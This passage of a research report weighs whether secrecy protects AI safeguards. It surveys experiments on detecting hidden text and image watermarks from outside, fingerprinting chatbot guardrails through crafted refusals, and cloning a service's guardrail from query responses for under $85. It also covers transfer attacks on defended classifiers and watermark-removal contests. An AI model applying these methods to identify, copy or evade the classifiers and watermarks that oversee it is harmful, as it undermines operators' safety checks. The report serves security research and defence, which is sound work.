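SDMI then tried to keep the findings secret with a legal threat. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that on 9 April 2001 SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, wrote to Edward Felten, the Princeton professor on the team. He warned that disclosing what the team had learned would go beyond the contest's click-through agreement and could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against circumventing copy protection. The letter leaked, and at least one website posted it with the full paper. The team did not present the paper at the Pittsburgh workshop they had written it for, but the paper appeared at a security conference in Washington later that year. The threat delayed formal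 publication by a few months and probably brought the paper many more readers.

The case shows that one expert team could quickly identify an undocumented design. However, the before-and-after recordings helped the team greatly, and a music pirate would not always have them. The challenge also does not show how much faster the team would have been with full documentation, because SDMI never ran a version that provided it.

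### BOWS

A later contest came closer to making that comparison. In Break Our Watermarking System, or BOWS, entrants received three marked greyscale photographs, each 512 pixels square, and had to remove the watermark with as little damage as possible. An online detector told them whether each altered picture still carried the mark. The contest ran from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006 (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007, *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*). For the first three months, entrants did not know the algorithm. On 15 March 2006 the organisers revealed which published algorithm they had used, and the contest continued for another three months without a prize.

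The organisers measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / *m*),

where *m* is the average squared change in brightness per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher figure means that the altered picture is closer to the marked one. Entries had to reach at least 30 decibels, which allows a typical change of about eight levels of brightness per pixel.

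Scott Craver, who had also worked on the SDMI challenge, won the first phase with two colleagues at Binghamton. In *How we broke the BOWS watermark*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) say that they reverse-engineered the watermark before making any serious attempt to remove it. They identified the mathematical transform of the picture that carried the mark, the frequency band it occupied, and a quirk that made the detector overreact to spikes of noise. Their winning entry averaged 39.22 decibels, a typical change of a little under three levels. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) generalises their method of feeding a detector experimental images and studying its outputs.

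After the organisers named the algorithm, Andreas Westfeld of Dresden, who had also worked on the preserved-statistics test, raised the best result to 58.07 decibels. That is about as much damage as changing one pixel in ten by a single level.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 15 December 2005 to 15 March 2006 | 15 March to 15 June 2006 |
| **Algorithm** | Secret | Revealed |
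| **Online detector** | Available | Available |
| **Best average quality** | 39.22 dB | 58.07 dB |

The improvement may not be due entirely to the disclosure, because entrants in the second phase also had three more months and what they had learned in the first. Westfeld finished about 18 decibels ahead of his nearest rival, who had the same information about the algorithm. Knowing the design may have been necessary for his result, but it was evidently not enough for the other entrants to match it.

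Not all successful entrants had to identify the mechanism. Piva and Barni (2007), in *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest*, report that the most successful attack was the sensitivity attack, in which the attacker observes how a detector responds to many slightly different versions of a picture. Some forms of this attack require no knowledge of the algorithm. Comesaña and Pérez-González also used sensitivity attacks, but they tried guessing the key as well, which requires knowing the algorithm. Disclosing the algorithm therefore made at least one new attack possible, but entrants could already succeed without that disclosure by using the detector's responses.

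Whether secrecy protected the watermark in BOWS depends on what counts as a successful attack. People removed the watermark and kept the picture at acceptable quality while the design was still secret, but the best entrant removed it with almost no damage only after the design was public. Most people who want to strip a watermark would presumably settle for acceptable quality.

### Hiding that survived publication

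Steganographers meanwhile became better at hiding messages from people who knew exactly how they did it. A leading example, from 2010, is HUGO, short for Highly Undetectable steGO. Older programs spread their changes evenly or at random, but HUGO is adaptive, which means it estimates how much changing each pixel would disturb the picture's statistics and puts most of its changes where they disturb them least, such as in grass or gravel rather than clear sky. Its designers found that it could hide messages seven times as long as a standard older method could at the same risk of detection.

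They then made HUGO the target of a contest, Break Our Steganographic System (BOSS), which ran from September 2010 to January 2011. This time the organisers disclosed the whole method. Entrants had HUGO's code and thousands of ordinary photographs, so they could make their own training examples. They had to work out which of 1,000 test pictures contained a hidden message. Roughly half did, at 0.4 bits per pixel. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a message at that rate is about 13,000 bytes, or roughly 2,000 words of English.

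The winning team in the BOSS contest classified 80.3% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. In *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011), the winners call HUGO one of the most advanced steganographic systems ever published. They were among the field's most experienced detector builders and worked for months on a fully public design, with long messages to look for, but still got about one picture in five wrong. Detectors improved after the contest, so the figure describes the state of the art in early 2011. BOSS shows that a hiding method can keep much of its protection after it is published, but not what secrecy would have added, since nobody ran a parallel contest with a secret HUGO.

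Hiding less is another defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. The square root law says that the amount of data a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the size of the cover. The reasoning is easy to follow in a simplified case. Suppose a picture has *n* pixels and the sender changes *k* of them, and that each change moves some statistic by an amount δ. The statistic also varies naturally from picture to picture, and if the pixels are independent, this natural variation has a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The hidden message therefore stands out from the background by

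*k*δ / (σ√*n*).

To keep this ratio constant as *n* grows, the sender must increase *k* in proportion to √*n*, so a picture with four times as many pixels can safely hold only twice as many changes. If the sender instead always changes 1% of the pixels, the message stands out ten times as much in a picture of a million pixels as in one of 10,000, and in a large enough picture the warden is practically certain to notice it.

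*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested this with four detection methods and various message and picture sizes, and found close agreement. The law does not apply to a perfectly secure system, where Cachin's gap is zero and capacity grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover. But *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever build such a system for photographs or other complex media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows the true statistics of ordinary files. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, therefore recommends the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems, which in practice include most that hide data in pictures.

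The same arithmetic applies to watermarks that leave a detectable trace, and it works against the developer hiding them. The developer cannot make only a few changes, because it wants its own detector to recognise even short passages or small pictures. It may also mark millions of outputs with the same mechanism. If the marks all shift some statistic in the same direction, an outsider who collects enough outputs can find a shift too small to see in any one of them.

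### Outside the laboratory

All these accuracy figures come from tests in which the researchers knew a lot about the pictures. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a 2013 position paper by leading researchers in the field, acknowledges that most published results, including the writers' own, apply only "in laboratory conditions". A detector learns the statistics of ordinary pictures from its training set. A different camera or processing method changes those statistics, often by more than a hidden message would, and the detector's error rate rises. The BOSS entrants had this problem because some of the test pictures came from a camera not represented in their training collection.

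The organisers of ALASKA, a later contest, set out to include these difficulties in the test. According to Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*, the contest differed from BOSS by using colour pictures from a wide range of sources, several hiding schemes instead of one, and a scoring rule designed to rule out high false-positive rates. ALASKA now offers researchers a collection of 80,000 raw images, sorted by camera model.

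False positives matter so much outside the laboratory because hidden messages are rare there. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of ordinary pictures and 80% of altered ones, as in BOSS, and an investigator runs it on 100,000 pictures, 100 of which contain a message. It finds 80 of the 100 but also flags 19,980 ordinary pictures, so only about one flagged picture in 250 contains a message.

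Identifying an AI watermark is easier in both respects. An outsider can take hundreds of samples from the system under study, so there is less risk of training on the wrong kind of material. All or most of those samples also carry the mark, so there is no need to search for a few marked items among many unmarked ones. However, the outsider usually has no copy of the same model without the watermark and has to work out what its unmarked output would have looked like, which the SDMI entrants did not have to do.

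### How far the comparison goes

In the prisoners' problem, prisoners planning an escape hide their messages from the warden guarding the prison. With a watermark, the defender does the hiding instead. The developer hides the mark, and the attacker, like the warden, examines files for traces of it. Progress in steganalysis is therefore a warning for developers who rely on a hidden watermark, while progress in steganography, such as HUGO, helps them.

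Mistakes also matter less for an attacker than for a warden. A police force that acts on a detector with a 20% error rate will accuse many innocent people. An attacker who misidentifies a watermark while trying to remove it usually loses only a few hours and can try the next candidate. A detector too unreliable for a court could therefore be good enough for an attacker, particularly one who can check the result.

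But an attacker who identifies a watermark still has to defeat it. Anderson and Petitcolas contrast copyright marks with a prisoner's hidden message, which fails as soon as the warden knows it is there. Everyone involved may know that a copyright mark exists, and an attack succeeds only if it makes the mark useless, for example by removing it or by adding so many others that a court cannot tell which is genuine. Steganalysts' ability to name a hiding program from its traces is therefore evidence about *p*, the share of attackers who identify the mechanism, but not about how much more often those attackers succeed.

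Some marks, like the prisoners' messages, work only while nobody suspects them. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks of cabinet papers, had ministers' word processors encode the user's identity in the spaces between words. A minister who knew about this could have retyped the document to remove the mark. Detecting any trace of such a mark may be enough to defeat it.

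A secret watermark also has to resist attack for longer than the prisoners' messages did. The warden has to decide when a message passes through his hands, but a marked file may stay in circulation for decades. Anderson and Petitcolas imagined a pirate in 2047 using that year's technology to remove a mark from a 1997 recording. An AI developer can change the watermark it puts on future pictures, but not the one on pictures that people have already downloaded.

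The comparison is weakest for classifiers and filters, which leave no mark in an ordinary answer for a steganalyst to find. They do reveal their verdicts, though, and the BOWS detector is a better precedent for those. It showed entrants only whether a watermark was still there and how much they had damaged the picture. Craver and his colleagues worked out the main features of an unknown design from results like these in less than three months. However, a detector for a single watermark is much simpler than a classifier trained on many kinds of harmful request, and an AI company can suspend an account that sends it thousands of strange queries.

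## Experiments on identifying a deployed safeguard from outside

The SDMI and BOWS entrants had a handful of recordings or pictures to study, while a chatbot's customer can collect as many answers as they are willing to pay for. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested whether such answers are enough to reveal a hidden watermark in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. Like an ordinary customer, they could write requests and read replies, but could not change any settings or see the model's word probabilities. They built tests for three families of text watermark, covering seven published variants, and tried them on seven open models that they had watermarked themselves, so they knew the right answers.

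### Traces of three kinds of text watermark

A Red-Green watermark uses a secret key and the last few words of the text to sort the vocabulary into green and red words. It raises the scores of the green words, which the owner's detector counts. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue with "apples" or "pears", and the watermark adds 2 to every green word's score. If only "apples" is green, the watermark multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. After different words, "pears" may be the green one, and the probability of "apples" falls to 12%. The test has the model choose from a few words in many contexts and checks whether their probabilities shift this way. It also varies the earlier part of the text, which can change a model's ordinary word probabilities but not which words are green.

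The designers of Fixed-Sampling and Cache-Augmented watermarks tried to avoid such swings by preserving the model's output distribution. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the original probability that the word *y* follows the text *x*, and *P*<sub>k</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability under the key *k*. They require that

E<sub>k</sub>[*P*<sub>k</sub>(*y* | *x*)] = *P*(*y* | *x*),

where the average runs over all possible keys. But a real service uses one key, or a few. If half of all keys lead to "tea" in some context and half lead to "coffee", the average is an even split, while a service with a single key may produce "tea" every time.

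A Fixed-Sampling watermark replaces the random draws that pick each word with a long secret list of numbers, and starts each answer at a random place in the list. The same request with the same starting place always produces the same answer, so a list with *m* entries allows at most *m* different answers to any one request. After *n* requests, the expected number of different answers is

*m* [1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

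Over 1,000 requests, a marked model would give about 251 different answers if the list has 256 entries and about 791 if it has 2,048. An unmarked model would give about 1,000 if it writes a long enough passage each time, so the test only has to count repeats.

A Cache-Augmented watermark records recent contexts and switches off when one recurs, to avoid repeating the same bias. This lets an outsider collect unwatermarked output from the same model, which is usually unavailable when studying AI output. A test for the watermark compares 75 answers in an already recorded context with 75 in a fresh one. If the model's choices differ by more than chance would explain, there is probably a watermark.

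The table shows each test's cost at November 2024 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4o and how often the test found the right watermark in five models from Mistral and Meta. The detection rates use a 5% significance level, so a test should raise a false alarm in about one run in twenty.

| Family | Requests | Cost | Runs that detected the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red-Green** | 8,100 | $2.43 | 54–100% |
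| **Fixed-Sampling** | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% |
| **Cache-Augmented** | 150 | $0.10 | 56–100% |

The low figures came from a few combinations of model and watermark settings, and most rates were above 90%. On unmarked models, no test raised a false alarm in more than 10% of runs. The Red-Green test did worse on another model, Qwen2-7B, where the typical run missed the watermark in two of eight settings.

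Gloaguen and colleagues could also estimate some of a watermark's settings after finding it. From the same 1,000 answers, they estimated the length of a 2,048-entry list at 1,831 to 2,107, depending on the model. For Red-Green watermarks, they estimated how much the watermark raises the green words' scores and, with at least 5,000 more requests, how many preceding words affect the sorting. An outsider can therefore learn much of the watermark's design from these estimates, but not its key.

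### Commercial services

The same tests found no watermark on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The three services may have had none, or they may have had a kind the tests do not cover. Gloaguen and colleagues could not tell which, and drew no conclusion.

After the researchers had written their tests, Google released SynthID's text watermark, a design they had not had in mind. SynthID works quite differently from earlier Red-Green watermarks, but its bias also depends on the preceding words. The Red-Green test easily detected it on an open Google model once the researchers had matched one of the test's settings to it. They found no sign of the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's API, which is consistent with Google's statement that only the Gemini website and app used it. They did not test the website because they would have had to collect thousands of answers by hand.

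So the tests can detect a new design if it shares a basic property with an old one. If a published method works on the live service as it did in the laboratory, a developer who uses it should therefore not expect to keep that choice secret from someone willing to spend a few dollars. That condition mattered a great deal when somebody tried the Red-Green test on Claude two years later.

### Watermarks that are harder to find

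A developer can try to hide the watermark by using it less. Switching it off for every second request had little effect, and only one Cache-Augmented variant escaped detection, and only narrowly. Leaving a random 5% of words unwatermarked hid a Fixed-Sampling watermark with a 2,048-entry list from a test with 1,000 requests, but not one with 256 entries. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a watermark that works only where the preceding words are hard to predict. It approximates a scheme that is provably undetectable in the strict sense but too slow for practical use. The approximation was harder for outsiders to find, but it gave the owner's detector a weaker signal.

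In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off. They wanted a single test for all watermarks that a model adds as it writes, and tried it on eight published schemes and nine open models. The test compares how a change of key affects the answers to two similar questions. The effects resemble each other if there is a watermark, but otherwise the differences are just noise, so their similarity should be close to zero.

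With 10,000 samples per model, the average similarity was between 0.25 and 0.81 for the eight watermarking schemes and about 0.03 for unwatermarked models. A simpler version of the test needed only about 1,000 samples, but it could not detect watermarks that use a fixed list of keys.

Liu and colleagues then designed a watermark to defeat their own test. Water-Bag picks a key at random from a small collection for each answer, so an outsider struggles to gather many answers under the same key. In one version of the test, going from one key to eight lowered the similarity from 0.32 to 0.07, close to the 0.06 for an unmarked model. But the owner's detector has to try every key, and the watermark was less robust to editing. After another model had rewritten the marked text, the detector's F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false detections, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

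In these experiments, concealing a text watermark meant using one that was easier to lose, even by accident. Secrecy could therefore be a poor choice for a university that wants to recognise lightly edited essays.

### A test on a service that says it has a watermark

Most of these results come from models that the researchers had marked themselves. In 2026 it became possible to try a published test on a commercial service whose owner had announced a watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 mark their text from launch. Anthropic has disclosed that the watermark is a version of SynthID's but has not disclosed its settings. Most people cannot check for it directly, and AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*).

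Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran the Red-Green test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Ten set-ups failed to find the watermark. The samples were smaller than in the original experiments, but samples of similar size were enough to detect SynthID on an open model.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic's software checks for repeated contexts differently from the published SynthID code. SynthID skips the watermark when a context has already appeared, and the published code looks for earlier appearances only in the model's own writing. A developer could easily include the user's request in that check, perhaps to avoid marking text that the model copies from the user. The published test relies on such copying, so it would then measure only unmarked words. When Desyatirikov made this change on the open model, the test could no longer distinguish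 it from a model without a watermark, although the watermark still worked elsewhere in the text. Whether Anthropic's software includes the user's request is unknown.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test to avoid this blind spot. The first version gave a positive result even on an open model without a watermark, because the wording of the request changed which word the model preferred. The second worked on the open model, but on Claude it also gave a positive result for a model that was not yet marked. In the third, which used about 5,000 usable answers from Fable, the model's preference for one word varied by 57 percentage points between contexts. On two older Claude models, which Anthropic had not yet marked, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

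Desyatirikov reported this result as inconclusive, although it looked like a watermark. Claude's safety classifier had refused 44% of the requests, and it had refused some contexts much more often than others, which could itself create a pattern. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that such uneven refusals would make the result inconclusive. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points under the same test.

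By November, Anthropic listed the two older models as marked. This allowed a better comparison, and Desyatirikov retested them with identical requests.

| Claude model | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 5** | 12 points (unmarked) | 47 points (marked) |
| **Haiku 4.5** | 7 points (unmarked) | 13 points (marked) |

This time the classifier refused nothing, and Sonnet 5's new preferences closely followed Fable's, as expected if both models used the same key. Two newer marked models showed the same pattern. Haiku 4.5 barely changed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but that only Anthropic's detector could show whether Fable's answers carry one.

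An outsider who knew that a watermark existed, and which published method it came from, thus needed several redesigns and a lucky change by the developer to find good evidence of it. Somebody who knew neither might well have given up after ten failures. This is the best evidence so far that undisclosed details can hinder fingerprinting on a live service, although it comes from one researcher and one company's models. It also suggests that detection rates measured on laboratory models overstate what outsiders can do outside the laboratory.

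*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a third party to check a text for a watermark without the key or the owner's help. The method uses a separate model to amplify traces of the watermark and compares the text with output known to be watermarked. This differs from examining a service, because the third party starts with a text and does not have to query the model that may have written it.

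### Telling guardrails apart

Classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs are often called guardrails. Outsiders can observe them only through refusals. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals are enough to identify four guardrails that anyone can download: WildGuard, LlamaGuard, LlamaGuard2 and LlamaGuard3.

Yang and colleagues' method, AP-Test, relies on classifiers making different mistakes. For each candidate guardrail, they prepared 50 harmless messages that it wrongly flags but others should let through. If a chatbot refuses most of them, it probably uses that guardrail. Finding these messages required their own copy of the candidate but no special access to the chatbot. Checking all four candidates on both requests and answers takes at most 400 messages.

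They scored each chatbot by comparing its refusal rate *r* with the rate *r*<sub>t</sub> at which the candidate itself flags the messages:

match score = [min(*r*, *r*<sub>t</sub>) / *r*<sub>t</sub>]².

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. For example, if the candidate flags 90% of the messages and the chatbot refuses 72%, the score is 0.64, which is a match. If the chatbot refuses 45%, the score is 0.25, which is not a match.

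Yang and colleagues built eleven chatbots on Llama 3.1 and eleven on GPT-4o. In each group, one chatbot had no guardrail and the others each had one of ten guardrails, including the four candidates. The test was right every time, whether the guardrail screened requests or answers. It was also right on 36 chatbots that covered every combination of one of five guardrails, or none, for requests and one of the same five, or none, for answers.

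Perfect accuracy is a little less impressive than it sounds, because only one chatbot in each group of eleven used WildGuard, and a test that always answered "no" would have been right 91% of the time. The scores are more convincing. For requests, the chatbot with WildGuard scored 1.00 on the WildGuard test, and no other chatbot based on Llama 3.1 scored above 0.05.

Related guardrails were harder to tell apart. When LlamaGuard3 screened a chatbot's answers, the test for LlamaGuard2 gave a score of 0.44, just below the threshold. Guardrails that screen answers are harder to test in general, because they receive only what the chatbot writes, and the chatbot may not reproduce the prepared message exactly. Two guardrails that Nvidia had developed from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the LlamaGuard test for requests. Yang and colleagues counted these results as correct because they wanted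 to recognise a guardrail or its descendants, but the test therefore cannot always tell a modified version from the original.

The method also depended on how the messages were prepared. When they were not built from ordinary questions, a chatbot with the original LlamaGuard refused 98% of the messages meant for LlamaGuard3, while the chatbot with LlamaGuard3 refused 92%.

### What a short list of candidates leaves out

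All the successful identifications so far relied on a list of known designs that the researchers, like the steganalysts, could study in advance, which makes the task much easier. Yang and colleagues excluded rule-based filters, moderation services built from general chatbots with special instructions, and companies' privately developed guardrails. They called identifying a privately developed guardrail a harder problem.

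They defend the short list on the grounds that many developers use free guardrails rather than build their own. In March 2025, people downloaded LlamaGuard3 more than 335,000 times and one of Nvidia's guardrails derived from LlamaGuard more than a million times. Downloads don't show that a guardrail protects a public service, but a small company that needs a guardrail quickly has good reason to choose one of these.

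Unlike the steganalysts' classifiers, AP-Test checks each candidate guardrail separately, so it can reject them all when the deployed one is not on the list. It correctly rejected every candidate for chatbots protected by ShieldGemma, a family of guardrails from Google. An outsider then learns only that the guardrail is none of the candidates, which is of little use against a private design.

The accuracy figures therefore apply only to listed designs. Suppose that 40% of chatbots use a guardrail on the list and that the test never makes a mistake. An attacker who picks a chatbot at random will then identify its guardrail 40% of the time. This average hardly matters to an individual developer, because the share *p* of attackers who could identify the mechanism may be close to 1 for a company that installed LlamaGuard3 unchanged and close to 0, at least by this method, for one that trained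 its own classifier on private data.

The 36 combinations of guardrails also did not amount to a realistic layered system. A large company may combine its own classifiers with word lists, account checks and a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and the user may see the same refusal whichever of these caused it. Yang and colleagues tested only whether guardrails could be identified. An attacker who has identified an open guardrail can study a copy of it in private, but the experiments did not measure how much this helps.

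### Copying a guardrail without naming it

An attacker who cannot identify a guardrail may still be able to imitate it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They sent requests to each service, trained a small open model on the responses, and concentrated further training on cases where the model and the service disagreed. The attack requires enough access to the service but no list of candidate guardrails, and it cost less than $85 in fees.

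The paper's headline figure, a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, comes from a multiple-choice test about ethical and philosophical values. It doesn't show that a copy would block the same requests as the original more than nine times out of ten. Yao and colleagues also tested whether the copies could separate harmless from malicious requests. Accuracy was between 84% and 90%, and the copies missed between 15% and 27% of the malicious requests. These results measure how often a copy was right, not how often it agreed with the service it was copying.

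The copies were also less safe than the originals on one set of jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a chatbot to break its rules. LlamaGuard gave ChatGPT's responses an average harmfulness score of 0.025 and its copy's responses 0.201. The scores for Qwen3 and its copy were 0.054 and 0.294. The gap was smaller for prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. On these, ChatGPT scored 0.164 and its copy 0.219. An attacker who relied on such a copy would have a rough guide to what the service refuses, with many errors on borderline requests.

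It is also unclear which safeguards the copies reproduced. Yao and colleagues queried whole services, and a refusal from ChatGPT may come from a separate guardrail or from the way OpenAI trained the model itself. An attacker may not care which, because either can block a request. But the experiment does not show that anyone can extract a particular classifier from a commercial service, and it reveals little about how the service's safeguards are combined.

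Copying the guardrail takes many requests, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Yao and colleagues recommend watching for suspicious series of queries, withholding or blurring the responses to them, and changing the guardrail's rules over time so that any copy goes out of date. They did not test how well any of these measures works.

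## Experiments comparing informed and uninformed attackers

Knowing which safeguard is deployed helps an attacker only if it changes what the attacker can do. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this for image classifiers, programs that label a photograph as, for example, a dog or a truck. The secret they studied was whether the developer had defended its classifier at all, which is about the smallest secret a developer can keep.

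### Attacks prepared on a stand-in model

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture through changes too small for a person to notice. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the picture on their own model, called the surrogate, and then submits it to the developer's model, called the target. Developers can defend a model, for example by training it to label such pictures correctly, so the attacker has to choose between a defended and an undefended surrogate.

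Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 public models, 92 undefended and 89 defended. They set aside 18 as surrogates and ran nine published attacks on the rest, which were the targets. The pictures came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). The table gives the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks.

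| Pictures | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| **CIFAR-10** | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| **ImageNet** | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| **ImageNet** | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target. The effect was largest for the strongest attacks. One of these, VNI-FGSM, added 3.4 percentage points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 points with a defended one. Two of the weakest attacks did not follow the pattern on ImageNet.

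In a further test with ten defended surrogates, from the weakest to the most robust, the more robust ones were not consistently more useful to the attacker. To choose a useful surrogate, the attacker only needed to know that the target had some defence. Fenaux and colleagues did not separately test attackers who knew which defence the target used.

### The value of the secret against a good guesser

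An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence can still guess. To measure how much secrecy helps against an attacker who guesses well, Fenaux and colleagues modelled the decision as two games. In the Nash game, the developer and the attacker choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the developer chooses first and the attacker sees that choice before responding. In both, the attacker tries to maximise the target's error rate and the developer tries to minimise it. The difference between the two games' results measures how much transparency hurts the developer.

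These are the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A developer who has to reveal its choice will defend the model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A developer who can hide its choice does slightly better by leaving the model undefended now and then, because defended surrogates work a little less well on undefended targets. Let *q* be the probability that it does so. The attacker has no reason to prefer either surrogate when

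58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*),

which gives a *q* of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy has saved the developer 0.34 percentage points.

With the same attack on CIFAR-10, secrecy provided no benefit, because defending the model was the developer's better choice whatever the attacker did. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

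Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's defence status can improve its security. In their games, however, secrecy helps only a developer who sometimes departs from what the attacker expects. A developer who always defends its model gains nothing by keeping quiet if the attacker already expects a defence. In a zero-sum game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the developer could even publish its odds, the 21.5% figure, without helping the attacker, as long as the result of each draw stays hidden. That result then serves as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, and everything else can be public.

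Secrecy provides much more protection against an attacker who guesses badly. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the ImageNet model is undefended causes an error rate of 30.01% instead of 36.41%. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake lowers the error rate from 29.47% to 15.68%. Secrecy therefore reduces the error rate by roughly 6 to 14 percentage points when the attacker guesses wrong, but by only a fraction of a point when the attacker reasons well. The mistake is easy to make, since even researchers who benchmark these attacks have used only undefended surrogates, according to Fenaux and colleagues.

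Differences of less than a point between the games are unreliable. Replacing one defended surrogate with another changed VNI-FGSM's result against defended CIFAR-10 models by 1.6 points, more than the benefit of secrecy in any of the 18 cases. The games also count only attacked pictures. Undefended models were more accurate on ordinary pictures (94.0% against 87.7% on CIFAR-10), which gives a developer another reason to leave a model undefended. The attackers also could not query the target before attacking, whereas a chatbot's users can, and might find out whether it has a defence before choosing an attack.

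### A contest with two tracks

The BOWS organisers revealed their watermark's design halfway through the contest, so informed entrants also had more time. Erasing the Invisible (2024), a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, ran an informed and an uninformed track at the same time, from 16 September to 7 November. Entrants in both tracks had to remove invisible watermarks from pictures while keeping the image quality high. In the informed track, each picture had a label giving its watermarking method. In the uninformed track, the organisers withheld the methods, as they said companies commonly do.

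The contest drew 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the pictures on average. The winners of both tracks published the leading scores in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025). Lower is better in every column.

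| Place | Uninformed: marks still detected | Uninformed: quality loss | Informed: marks still detected | Informed: quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 4.3% | 0.136 | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| **Second** | 6.3% | 0.158 | 5.0% | 0.176 |
| **Third** | 8.7% | 0.177 | 12.7% | 0.222 |

Each track had 300 pictures, so the winners failed on 13 when they did not know the methods and on 11 when they did. Their uninformed entry also damaged the pictures slightly less, according to a score that combines eight measures of quality. Only one other team finished in the top three of both tracks, and it had fewer failures and did less damage in the uninformed one. These scores show no clear advantage from knowing the methods.

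The table is not a controlled comparison. The two tracks used different pictures, and probably different mixtures of watermarks, so one track may have been easier. Teams could enter both and carry over what they learned. The uninformed track also had a larger first prize ($3,200, against $1,200 for the informed track), which may have attracted more effort.

The uninformed entrants also learned about the watermarks from the pictures themselves. Shamshad and colleagues sorted the 300 pictures into four groups by the traces they found. For three groups, they reused all or part of an attack they had built for the informed track. They saw no trace in the fourth group, about a third of the pictures, so they used a stronger generic attack, and these pictures lost the most quality. This is a hint that knowing the method does help an attacker, although the watermarks in that group may just have been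 harder to remove.

Entrants could also submit their pictures up to five times a day and see the scores, which let them test guesses about the method. Somebody with no access to a company's detector cannot do this. In this contest, hiding the method did little to stop skilled teams who had feedback and seven weeks to work. The contest did not measure how they would have done without the feedback, or how much time the labels saved.

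Knowing the method did allow some very effective specialised attacks. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an attack that removed StegaStamp, one of the two watermarks in the informed track, from all 150 pictures that carried it, with a quality loss of 0.130. The team came fifth out of 65.

### The same watermarks, with and without a guess

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (*Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, 2026) cite the contest as evidence that informed attackers do better, but the leading scores barely support this. Their own experiment is better evidence because it uses the same eight image watermarks throughout. Their attack disrupts a watermark by adding a second one, and the best choice of second watermark depends on the first. They tried this with the watermarking method known, and again with a classifier guessing the method from the image alone.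 They also tried four attacks that work the same way on any watermark.

The classifier was trained on 400 pictures for each watermarking method and 400 with no watermark. It correctly classified 95.3% of new pictures from the same collection and 87.8% of pictures from another. Attackers who relied on its predictions did nearly as well as attackers who knew the method. The table shows how many watermarks in the second collection the owner's detector still detected after the attacks, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

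| Watermark | Attack chosen by guessing the method | Best generic attack |
|---|---|---|
| **StegaStamp** | 22% | 90% |
| **Tree-Ring** | 28% | 93% |
| **ZoDiac** | 46% | 86% |
| **Video Seal** | 5% | 11% |
| **Pixel Seal** | 3% | 3% |
| **Stable Signature** | 4% | 1% |
| **RoSteALS** | 99% | 98% |
| **WAM** | 86% | 1% |

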